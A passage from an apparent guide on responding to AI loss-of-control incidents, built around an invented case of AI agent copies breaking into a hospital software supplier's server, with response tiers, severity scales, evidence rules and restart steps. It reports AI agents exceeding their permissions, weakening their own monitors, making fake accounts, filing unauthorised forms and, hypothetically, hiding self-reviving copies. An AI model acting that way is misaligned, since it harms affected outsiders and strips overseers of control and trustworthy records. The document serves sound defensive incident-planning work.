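*H* includes only the harm that a stop would avoid. If most of the danger comes from a program already on the software firm's server, stopping the copies might avoid only $100 million of harm, which would raise the threshold to 12 per cent. *C* depends on how selectively the company can stop things. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without disrupting their services, and what the consequences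 of doing nothing would be.

#### When the estimate is a range

The advisers' range of 2 to 15 per cent includes the threshold, so the formula does not determine whether to stop the copies. At 2 per cent, leaving them running has an expected cost of $6 million, half the cost of stopping them. At 15 per cent, the expected cost is $45 million. Stopping the copies would therefore cost $6 million too much if the low estimate is right, while leaving them running would have an expected cost $33 million too high if the high estimate is right.

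Because the second mistake is much worse, command should lean towards stopping the copies. If 2 and 15 per cent are the only possibilities, leaving the copies running makes sense only if command thinks the higher estimate has less than about a 15 per cent chance of being right, which is hard to maintain when a third of the advisers believe that estimate.

#### When an hour would help

Command could also wait for the advisers to read the remaining logs. The table assumes that both estimates are equally likely to be right, that an hour's reading would show which one is, and that the danger is spread evenly over the next 24 hours. It also assumes that disconnecting the copies from the network for an hour would cost $200,000 and prevent them from doing harm during that hour. The figures are expected costs in millions of dollars.

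| Choice | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the copies running | 6.0 | 45.0 | 25.5 |
| Stop them now | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Wait an hour, then decide | 6.0 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| Cut the connection for an hour, then decide | 6.2 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

Waiting costs less on average than stopping at once, because half the time the company keeps its three weeks of work. But if a third of the danger falls in the next hour, the average cost of waiting rises to $16.5 million and stopping at once is better. The advisers should therefore tell command how soon the harm could come as well as how likely it is.

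Cutting the connection is the best choice in either case because the copies can't reach anyone while the advisers read. Command should usually look for a step like this, which is reversible and causes little disruption, before it leaves the danger in place to gain more certainty. The figures somewhat overstate the value of both kinds of delay because an hour's reading seldom settles a question completely.

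#### When money does not measure the harm

Suppose the $300 million covers repairs, legal claims and lost business, but the advisers also warn that about 4,000 patients could miss urgent appointments. They should report the number of patients without converting it into dollars. Otherwise they would be making a moral judgement on the chief executive's behalf and hiding it in a calculation.

Command can instead work backwards from the cost of stopping. At a probability of 2 per cent, avoiding the harm would have to be worth at least $600 million to justify a stop that costs $12 million. The financial harm accounts for half of that, so the chief executive has to decide whether protecting those patients is worth at least another $300 million. That is a hard question, but it needs only a yes or no answer. Command could also set a limit in advance, for example that the company will not knowingly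 run more than a 1 per cent risk of a stranger's death to save its own work.

The formula is easy to abuse because the company pays for the stop, while the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. A chief executive who set *H* at only the company's likely legal bill, say $40 million, would get a threshold of 30 per cent and leave the copies running. The arithmetic would be correct, but that value of *H* would be indefensible. If the company writes down what *H* includes, a board or regulator can at least see what was left out.

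Estimates of such probabilities are certainly rough for a new kind of system. But a chief executive who refuses to use them, on the grounds that nobody can make them, still has to stop the copies or leave them running, and either choice implies a view about how likely the harm is.

### The decision record

At seven o'clock the chief executive decides to cut the copies' connection for an hour. The record of that decision could be very short:

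> 07:00, chief executive. Cut the network connection of all thirty-nine copies until 08:00. Switch off any copy that does not respond, and accept the loss of its work. I chose this because the advisers expect to know by 08:00 whether the risk is nearer 2% or 15%, and we lose little from an hour offline. I valued the harm at $300 million plus the risk to patients. Two advisers think the risk is already high. If any other copy has logged in to an outside system, shut them all down. We will review this decision at 08:00.

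This records who made the decision, the risk they accepted, the dissent, and what would change the decision, so a deputy who takes over at half past seven does not have to guess. If the logs then support the higher estimate, the chief executive can stop the copies for good without debating the decision again.

Nobody should change the advisers' answer afterwards to match the decision. According to the SAGE guidance, decisions should be "informed rather than dictated by evidence", and it is good practice never to base a decision on a single strand of advice. If legal or commercial concerns influenced the chief executive, they should be recorded too.

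### Evidence in the first hours

The advisers can estimate *p* only from the records the first responders save. The engineer should start by writing down what she saw, without explaining it. "The copy sent a valid password to the software firm's server at 22:04" is an observation, while "the copy was trying to steal patient data" is an interpretation that could lead the advisers to look in the wrong place. If both go into the same note, people may be repeating the interpretation as fact within hours.

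In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute identified an incident in its own tests in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept its malicious code. The institute first published a report on what had happened and its immediate response. Its separate inquiry into why the model had behaved that way, described in AISI (2026), came out in October. Anthropic did its own analysis independently. Two analyses were better than one because the organisations had different interests in the answer.

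Explaining a model's actions often requires knowing how the test was set up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI test, run by an outside company, in which the model was told it had no internet access. It did have access, and it broke into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Investigators who saw only the model's actions could easily have misjudged the cause. The article recommends recording which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed.

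According to National Law Review, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends preserving, as far as an investigation needs them:

- the model's weights and the intermediate versions saved during training
- the test environment and its network logs
- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of the agent's actions and reasoning
- actions that the agent attempted but the system rejected.

Records of the rejected actions may show that another copy tried the same login and failed, but they are easy to discard because nothing came of those actions. Responders can't count on recreating lost evidence by running the model again. ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's workshop that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may behave differently under similar conditions.

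Organisations also have to keep these records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. In July 2026 a model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and TechRadar reports that, according to Anthropic, it went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine. Lawyers writing in National Law Review suggest working out how to reconcile longer retention with privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident occurs.

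Advisers should not rely on the suspect model to establish the facts. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence, and notes that agents have weakened their own monitors. The engineer can ask a copy of the model why it logged in, but should check its reply against the software firm's server log.

Using a different developer's model to read the logs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The October guidance warns that an agent's output may contain exploits aimed at the systems that monitor it, and such text could mislead any other model that reads it. So a person should check the few facts the decision depends on.

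### A proposed timetable for the first 72 hours

An informal proposal from August 2026 arranges these tasks into a timetable. It is an early sketch that its author published to invite criticism, and no company or government is known to have tried it. The timetable's periods mark changes of emphasis, so they can overlap.

In the first six hours, the company preserves evidence, pauses access to the affected model where it can, and tries to find out whether the behaviour will recur. By the end of the first day, it writes a preliminary report that ranks the possible explanations and gives its confidence in each. An independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence can challenge the report. On the second day, more experts assess the consequences while public officials decide, for example, whether to halt access or warn other companies. On the third day, the focus shifts to telling the public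 what happened, without details that would help someone repeat it.

The proposal's most useful idea is to keep doubts in the report as it moves from the company to the evaluator and then to officials. People tend to remove doubts to make a summary easier to read.

As a timetable, it is too slow for the invented case. It lists warning affected software maintainers among the second day's decisions, but the software firm needs a phone call within the hour because the stolen password still works. The independent evaluator may also be hard to find on a Sunday unless the company has already signed a contract and arranged access. A planner could keep the order of tasks for the investigation and allow warnings and stops whenever the evidence justifies them.

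### How the exchange fails

Advisers may soften their findings to suit the decision they think commanders prefer. Two signs of this are that successive drafts become milder although the evidence has not changed, and that advisers ask what the chief executive hopes to hear. Keeping every draft makes the changes visible. The chief executive can also help by not revealing a preference before receiving the advice.

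Sometimes a decision-maker consults one trusted expert privately. A chief executive may phone the engineer they know best and get an honest opinion that no other adviser has checked. The rest of the group will notice when the chief executive mentions a fact that is in none of the written answers. The UK Government wants SAGE to include the most appropriate experts rather than the most accessible, and not to depend too heavily on particular people. It would be unrealistic to ban private conversations, but the liaison can ask the expert to repeat the advice to the group so that others can correct it.

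People can leave dissent out of a summary without meaning to. In the invented case, someone might shorten the model answer to "most advisers put the risk at about 2 per cent". The sentence is true, but it omits the two advisers who said 15 per cent, and it would lead the chief executive to leave the copies running because 2 per cent is below the threshold. Command should be suspicious of a summary that gives one number where the original gave a range, or that uses the word "consensus" without a count. The simplest safeguard is for the liaison to deliver the advisers' own page and for the dissenters to write their own line on it.

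Experts can also end up making the decision themselves, often with good intentions. An adviser who is sure that the copies must stop may present shutting them down as the only workable option, or choose a value for *H* that makes the answer obvious. Command should be wary if advisers report a fatal flaw in every option except one, and can ask them to make the best case for the option they like least.

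The opposite failure occurs when commanders do the analysis. For example, the chief executive asks for the raw logs, and soon three executives are debating what one line means while nobody has decided whether to call the hospitals. This often starts because the official answer is late, as happened at Fukushima. A short answer on time, even one that mostly lists what the advisers don't know, gives the chief executive less reason to look for a better one. Commanders should still ask hard questions, such as what evidence supports the 2 per cent estimate, but they should not produce an estimate of their own.

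## Designing response tiers

A response plan sorts incidents into tiers so that responders don't have to work out whom to contact during an emergency. Each tier sets who decides, who advises, which actions are immediately available, who must be told and how long people have to act. Planners can borrow from cybersecurity, finance and public health, but nobody has shown that one set of tiers works better than another in a real AI incident.

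### What severity should measure

A response tier based on harm already done can be too low early in an incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses 13 kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the levels from reports of each incident, which works for a database because the ratings can wait until there are reports. In the invented case, the harm at four on Sunday morning would probably rate as negligible, because the hospitals still have their appointment lists.

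A response plan therefore needs to consider four other things:

- **Potential harm** is what could still happen, such as hospitals losing their appointments.
- **Spread** is how many agents, machines and organisations are involved.
- **Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long that would take.
- **Remaining control** is whether the company can still see what its agents are doing and stop them.

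Japan AISI uses two criteria, observability and controllability, that together resemble remaining control. They are worth rating separately because an engineer may be able to watch an agent but not stop it, or stop it but not reconstruct what it did.

Combining all the measures into one score can hide important differences between incidents. Suppose a company rates each measure from 0 to 10 and takes the average. A chatbot that gives patients across the country the wrong clinic opening hours might get 3 for harm done, 3 for potential harm, 9 for spread, 1 for irreversibility and 2 for loss of control. An agent that deletes a hospital's only archive of old scans might get 5, 2, 1, 10 and 0. Both incidents average 3.6, even though the company can correct the opening hours the same day but can't recover the scans.

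Irreversibility should instead set a minimum tier, whatever the other ratings are. The Frontier Model Forum is trying a similar idea in a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft adds up four ratings, but the extra capability a jailbreak gives an attacker sets both a floor and a ceiling for the others. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until it has considered comments. For incidents, the minimum tier should apply only to serious harm, because routine actions such as sending an email are also irreversible.

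### Triggers that people can observe

A good trigger describes what someone will see and doesn't require them to explain it first. "An agent has logged in to a machine that is not on its list" is a much better trigger than "The model is pursuing its own goals", because an engineer can read the first in a log, while the second may take weeks to establish.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that triggers depend on agreed definitions, which in turn depend on data that someone can collect. The AI company has no data on missed hospital appointments, and the hospitals can't see the agents' logs. The company should therefore base its triggers on its own records, but also treat a credible call from an outsider as a trigger.

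A plan should also cover the loss of information. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes monitor failures in its shutdown policies, and these failures should count as triggers for response tiers too.

### People, powers and time limits

The decision-maker in each tier should be the most junior person who can properly accept the consequences of the actions available there, from the engineer who pauses one agent to the executive who halts a training run. More consequential decisions should involve more advice. Consulting a full advisory body would slow down the engineer, but a phone call with one colleague is not enough for an executive deciding whether to accept a large risk.

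Each tier also needs actions that command has authorised in advance. The most useful ones, such as cutting a network connection, work quickly and are easy to undo. Notifications need deadlines because people tend to delay notifying others until the facts are clearer. A TechRadar contributor notes that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened.

Decisions need deadlines for the same reason. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour. He was discussing attacks by criminals and states that use AI agents, but a company faces the same delay with its own agents. A time limit helps only if the plan states what happens when it expires, and the simplest rule is to move the incident up a tier.

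### A four-tier plan

The table shows how a frontier developer might combine these elements. It is based on argument, and the times are starting points that a company should adjust after exercises. Tier 4 is the most serious. Any one of a tier's triggers is enough to enter that tier.

| | Tier 1: contained | Tier 2: breach | Tier 3: serious | Tier 4: beyond the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Triggers** | A barrier stops a forbidden action; a monitor raises an unexplained alert | An agent gets past a limit; a monitor fails; three tier 1 events share a cause within a week | Several agents get past a limit; an essential service is at risk; an order to stop fails; serious irreversible harm is likely | Agents run where the company can't stop them; lives are in immediate danger; essential services fail in several places |
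| **Decides** | Engineer on duty | Incident commander | Executive who accepts risk | Executive for the company's systems; government for public effects |
| **Advises** | Any technical colleague | On-call member of the advisory body | Full advisory body, in writing | Advisory body and the government AI institute |
| **Actions available at once** | Pause the agent; save its logs | Disconnect similar agents; cancel passwords; pause the training run or test overnight | Halt the run or test; withdraw the model from customers | Ask cloud providers to disconnect machines; give government the logs |
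| **Notifications** | Incident commander by the end of the shift | Affected outsiders within an hour; executive; head of the advisory body | Board; government contacts within two hours | Central crisis unit at once; the public, if a warning would help people protect themselves |
| **Time limit** | Explain the event within 30 minutes or move to tier 2 | Confirm containment within four hours or move to tier 3 | Executive reviews the response at least every four hours | Company and government review it every hour until the agents stop |

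Each tier includes the powers and duties of the tiers below it. If the executive and deputy can't be reached, the incident commander can use the tier 3 powers until one of them answers.

Anyone in the response should be able to raise the tier by pointing to a trigger, and an incident should be able to skip tiers. The person who will take over doesn't have to agree first, because otherwise an executive who didn't answer the phone could keep an incident in tier 2.

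Moving down a tier should be harder than moving up. The current decision-maker decides whether to move down, one tier at a time, after receiving written advice that the trigger no longer applies. An hour without alerts is weak evidence of that, particularly if the agent may have damaged the monitor.

The tiers describe the AI company's response, so other organisations may be at different levels. The software firm could be in its own most serious tier while the AI company is in tier 2. A government may use broader levels, such as those in Britain's *Amber Book*.

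### The break-in under this plan

At 04:00, the engineer sees that a copy has an open session on an outside server. The copy has got past a limit, so the incident starts in tier 2. She stops that copy and phones the incident commander. At 04:10, the commander orders her to disconnect the other thirty-nine.

Three copies use the older network connection and don't respond. A failed order to stop is a tier 3 trigger, so the commander calls the executive while the engineer switches off those three machines. At 04:20 a colleague discovers that the server belongs to a company that supplies appointment software to hospitals, which would also have put the incident in tier 3. The commander phones the company at 04:40, and it cancels the stolen password.

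By 06:10 the company has told its government contacts. The advisory body gives its first written answer at 06:30, before it has read the logs of eleven copies. The executive keeps everything disconnected. At 08:00 the logs show that no other copy logged in to an outside system, but the software firm has found a small program that the first copy left behind. The incident stays in tier 3 until someone works out what the program does.

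Without tiers, the chief executive ordered the disconnection at seven o'clock, 170 minutes later than it would have happened with them. At the earlier estimate of $200,000 an hour, the extra time offline would cost about $570,000. If the danger is spread evenly over the day, disconnecting early avoids expected harm of about $700,000 on the advisers' lower estimate and $5.3 million on their higher one. Disconnecting early is therefore worthwhile even on the lower estimate, but only because it is cheap and reversible.

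The incident would move to tier 4 if the program had copied itself to a rented machine that the company couldn't identify. No order inside the company would stop it then, and the executive would need a cloud provider, and possibly a government, to find the machine.

### How existing severity scales compare

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sorts cyberattacks mainly by how important the victim is and how serious the effects are. The lowest category includes an attack on one person, and the highest covers attacks that cause severe consequences or deaths through sustained disruption of essential services or damage to national security. The category also indicates who leads the response, from local police, who may handle the lowest, to ministers, who provide strategic leadership in the highest.

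The United States scores cyber incidents from 0 to 100 using a weighted average of eight factors, and the score corresponds to a priority level. The factors include how much the incident disrupts services, what information it affects, who the attacker is, how hard recovery will be and what harm could follow. US-CERT's public *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* uses notional values and recommends that organisations adapt them. An AI company would need to adapt them substantially, because it is not obvious how to score the attacker when the "attacker" is the company's own agent. A weighted average can also hide irreversible harm, even though difficulty of recovery is one of the factors.

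Two other scales deal specifically with loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, defines three classes by the restrictions on infrastructure that an incident would justify. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it would be to interrupt the harm). They derived three degrees from these.

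| Scale | Levels | What separates them | Where the break-in falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber categories | Six: localised, moderate, substantial, significant, highly significant, national emergency | Importance of the victim; actual or threatened effects | Probably significant, because it threatens an essential service |
| US cyber scoring | Six: baseline, low, medium, high, severe, emergency | Weighted average of eight factors | Perhaps medium, depending on the weights |
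| Gruetzemacher | Class 0: measures limited to about one data centre; Class 1: substantial restrictions on infrastructure; Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | The containment that the incident justifies | Class 0 at most |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation: some harm, fairly easy to contain; Bounded: great damage, hard to contain; Strict: permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | Severity and persistence | Deviation |

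The loss-of-control scales are too coarse for a company's plan, because almost everything a developer will handle falls into the lowest level. Stix and colleagues designed theirs to give policymakers a shared vocabulary, and they separate Deviation from Bounded using an economic threshold that US agencies apply to national-level events. Their highest degree covers human extinction, for which nobody can assign a decision-maker, so it is no use to responders.

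Responders also can't use Gruetzemacher's classes as triggers, because they have to decide which restrictions an incident justifies before they can classify it. The classes are more useful for deciding how much authority each restriction needs. Gruetzemacher would require extremely strong verification and the highest political approval for Class 2, because shutting down power and other vital infrastructure could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

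He also distinguishes between accidental and deliberate losses of control. For accidental ones, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For an AI that deliberately works against human control, he recommends escalating in steps. Each step requires approval and stays in place until responders have verified that the danger is over.

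Responders may not know which kind of failure they face. Gomez and colleagues considered including intent in their criteria but left it out, partly because people can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident. They point out that international health rules apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. A company can still get most of the benefit of Gruetzemacher's distinction by containing an incident quickly, as if the cause were accidental, and lifting the restrictions slowly, in case the agent is working against it.

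### China's emergency framework

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. It also sets four grades, from ordinary to especially serious, for natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. Warnings have a separate scale of blue, yellow, orange and red. In February 2025 the government extended this framework to AI by including AI safety in its revised national emergency plan.

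The law leaves the criteria for grading an AI incident to the State Council or to departments it chooses. A 2025 guide to emergency response from China's cybersecurity standards committee appears to set grades for incidents involving generative AI services. The guide is for companies that provide AI services, so it is unclear how well its grades would fit an agent that acts in unintended ways during a private test.

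The separate scale for warnings is worth copying. It lets officials issue a red warning about a typhoon before anyone is hurt, without recording a disaster that hasn't happened. An AI company could similarly record that an incident has caused no harm so far but needs a tier 3 response.

### What current escalation rules miss

Gomez and colleagues made one of the few attempts to test escalation rules on actual events. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international coordination and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for full escalation and two for a lesser alert. The other three needed no international response.

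The criteria worked well for a state-sponsored hacking campaign, where the harm was severe and AI's role was clear, but less well for harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one image might rate as 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but together they could reach 4 or 5. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for combining related events, whereas European financial rules require firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. The worked table follows the European principle, with three related events triggering tier 2.

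Some legal thresholds are also difficult to apply. The EU's AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer can't easily detect these in its own data. California's thresholds are clear but very high. An incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below the thresholds in both laws.

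Tiers work particularly badly for continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If the presence of such users triggers a response, the company will be in a permanent emergency, but if it doesn't, the company may never respond. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change instead, as banks do with fraud losses. For example, a company could move to tier 2 if the figure stays a quarter above its usual level for two weeks. It would first need to define the figure consistently and measure it continuously.

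The study is limited because the researchers tested their own criteria on only ten cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. It is also unclear how two cases passed the test for severity, since the study reports that neither reached the required level in any single category of harm. The first criterion is whether AI caused the incident, so the researchers discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An international body can wait for confirmation, but a company that waited would lose the first hours of its response.

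### Emergency thresholds since 2025

In July 2025 Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and governments had no shared definition of the problem. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

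The United States has since made progress on definitions. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines control incidents and near misses, and asks organisations to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for them. It also recommends a policy setting out the intended responses to defined scenarios, which is close to a tiered plan. The agencies say severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they have not yet published a severity scale. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for possible breaches of critical security boundaries is a clear trigger, but it covers only one company.

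Incident reporting has changed faster than emergency thresholds. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents.

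A duty to report does not define when an emergency begins. Even if the engineer's company discloses the break-in immediately, officials will still have no agreed threshold for taking charge. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guidance for AI, and ExecutiveGov reports that participants in its May workshop discussed using consistent terms to classify incidents. Revised guidance and consistent terms would make a common threshold easier to write, but officials would still have to set one.

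### Late triggers and false alarms

Few people will dispute triggers based on harm, but these triggers may operate only after the best chance to act has passed. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft within minutes but never see the harm, which could happen months later in another country. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to state officials, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

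A company could instead base triggers on capability, for example by entering tier 2 whenever a model shows that it can break into a well-defended server. This would give early warning, but a company with several advanced models might be in tier 2 every week. It would also have to revise the threshold regularly. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks measures each one against what existing tools can do, so the same score will mean something different in 2028 than it does now.

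For most tiers, the best trigger is an agent breaching a limit, which falls between capability and harm. In the visa case, the State Department processed none of the applications, so a trigger based on harm might never have operated. One based on capability could have gone off for any model able to fill in a form. A trigger for submitting anything to a real government website could have stopped the model after the first application, if the company was monitoring for it.

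Some events are dangerous enough to justify a high tier before any harm occurs. Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions for this: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. Their examples are AI assistance with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model. International health rules similarly require notification of even a single smallpox case.

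A plan can start unclear cases in a high tier and lower them once the facts are known, which protects against the worst mistakes but produces false alarms. Suppose a company gets 50 unclear alerts a month, one of which is serious. If each alert calls out three people for an hour, the company spends 147 person-hours a month on false alarms. The company may be able to spare the time, but by the fortieth call people will answer more slowly, and some will start to assume that nothing is wrong. Hospitals have had this problem with bedside monitors that sound too often.

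A company can reduce alarm fatigue by starting with strong containment but few people. The engineer disconnects the suspect agent straight away but calls only one colleague, and the wider response begins if they can't explain the alert within 30 minutes. This works when disconnecting an agent causes little disruption, but it works badly for a model that hospitals rely on.

The company should also count how often it lowers an incident's tier. If it lowers the tier of 49 out of 50 incidents, it should rewrite the trigger, since staff who learn to ignore one alarm may ignore others. If it never lowers a tier, the triggers are probably set too high, and the company may be finding out about incidents late.

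### Stepping down and restarting

By Monday the agents have been offline for a day, everyone is tired and the research team wants to resume its test. A company can step down its response without restarting the agents. For example, it might move from tier 3 to tier 2 because the hospitals are safe, but keep the forty copies switched off for a week.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses. If responders lift the restrictions after only containing the system, they may return to the situation they started with. He describes an extreme case in which an AI hides copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that revives it when the news suggests the emergency is over. No known incident resembles this, but a simpler version is quite plausible. The program left on the software firm's server might do nothing until the copies can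 reach the network again.

The advisory body should certify that the company has contained the incident. Its written statement should separate what it has checked from what it is assuming, and people who want the test to resume should not write that statement. An outside evaluator could repeat the most important checks. The advisory body can certify only the company's own systems, so the software firm must decide whether its server is clean. The company should wait for the firm's answer if restarting the test could put the server at risk again.

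The executive responsible for accepting risk then decides whether the remaining danger is tolerable. If the incident reached tier 4, the executive can accept risk on the company's behalf but not on the public's, so government should agree before the agents resume. If government has no legal power to prevent a restart, it has to rely on the company's promise to wait.

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA sets out what a company should do before its agents resume. As summarised by lawyers in National Law Review, it recommends these steps:

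1. Rebuild the system from versions known to be clean, including the model's weights, the software around it and the settings of its tools.
2. Fix or report any weakness that the agent exploited.
3. Confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work.
4. Check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.
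5. Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare a report on the incident.

The first step may lose more work than expected. In the invented case, the company could return each copy to its state just before the break-in at ten on Saturday night. But if the first copy found the password on Wednesday and kept it in its notes, the Saturday version would still have it. The company would have to go back to Wednesday or earlier and lose several more days of work. The research team will prefer the later date, which is another reason for someone else to choose the date.

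Replaying the incident is a good minimum test, because controls that miss the same break-in twice are inadequate. Passing the test doesn't show that the controls would work against similar break-ins, since a new rule might block the software firm's server and leave every other outside server open. The people checking the controls should also try variations, such as a different password or a different route to the internet.

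The agencies also warn that if an incident happens while a model is still learning, recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If the company trains the model to avoid whatever set off the alarm, the model may learn to stay off other people's servers, or it may learn to enter them without setting off the alarm. Both outcomes would look like success on the company's monitors, so the company needs a separate test that was not used in the training.

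Gruetzemacher suggests that restored systems should run in a "safe mode" until responders have fully verified that the threat is gone. For the forty copies, this could mean running one without a network connection for a day, then five with access to a short list of machines, and the rest only after the advisory body has read the logs from both stages. The incident should stay in at least tier 2 throughout, with the incident commander on call. If any copy tries the old password again, the engineer can stop all of them without asking permission, and the company goes back to the first stage.

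## Acting when harm spreads faster than people can confer

In the worked example, ten minutes passed between the engineer noticing the break-in and the incident commander ordering her to disconnect the other copies. That was quick enough because one agent had entered one server. If the agent had left behind a self-copying program, that program might have reached thousands of servers before the advisory body gave its first answer at 06:30. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Some of the best measurements of harm at that speed come from ordinary software.

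### How software harm differs

Harm that spreads through software is harder to plan for than a flood, because emergency planners usually know roughly how fast a flood will rise and which towns it will reach. Copying a program takes almost no effort, so an agent that can break into one server can try ten thousand others with little extra work. Customers of the same supplier often run the same version of its product, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Network connections cross borders with almost no delay, so most of the victims may be outside the country where the harm began.

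Some AI developers release models with "open weights", which means that anyone can download the models' weights. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw a week after release, it cannot recall the downloaded copies or switch them off.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a weakness in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured its progress from traffic on several networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in total. About 43 per cent of the infected machines were in the United States and 12 per cent in South Korea.

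The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites had blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The sites were also lucky that Slammer used a channel that carried little else of importance. Moore and colleagues point out in their later article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that if the worm had used the channel for ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm itself. They concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

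That conclusion is sound for stopping a worm in progress, but a much slower measure would also have worked. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability about six months earlier, and machines with the patch installed were safe.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty software update caused the outage of July 2024, with no attacker or self-copying program involved. CrowdStrike, whose security software many large organisations run on their Windows computers, released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines that received the update crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

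Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes stopped more machines from crashing but did not repair those that already had. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* explained that some kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file, so their owners had to use a workaround. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99 per cent of the company's Windows software to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

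The update also spread so widely because CrowdStrike had built a fast way to send customers new defences. The company releases new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was of a different type, designed for responding quickly to new methods of attack, and CrowdStrike released it without those stages. An automatic check missed the error because the check itself had a bug. Afterwards the company promised to release such files gradually too.

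An automatic order to shut down every copy of an AI model would travel by a similar fast route. While harm is spreading, a company has to send an emergency stop everywhere at once, but it can install the stopping mechanism in stages beforehand and test it on a few machines first.

### The arithmetic of delay

Decision delay is the time from the first detectable sign of an incident to the moment a chosen action takes effect. If the number of affected systems doubles every *d* minutes, a delay of *L* minutes multiplies it by

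2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose a program left by an AI agent spreads between servers and doubles every 30 minutes. This speed is plausible, since infections by the 2001 worm Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. A 20-minute delay leaves about 1.6 times as many affected servers, and a three-hour delay leaves 64 times as many. The program would spread from 10 servers to 10,000 in about ten doublings, or five hours, and responders must detect it, get advice, decide and act within that time.

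The table compares three ways of using it, with invented times in minutes. Each starts with ten affected servers at the first detectable sign.

| | Advisers confer first | Staff act on a trigger | Software acts on a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advice | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Decision delay | 300 | 105 | 61 |
| Affected servers | 10,240 | 113 | 41 |

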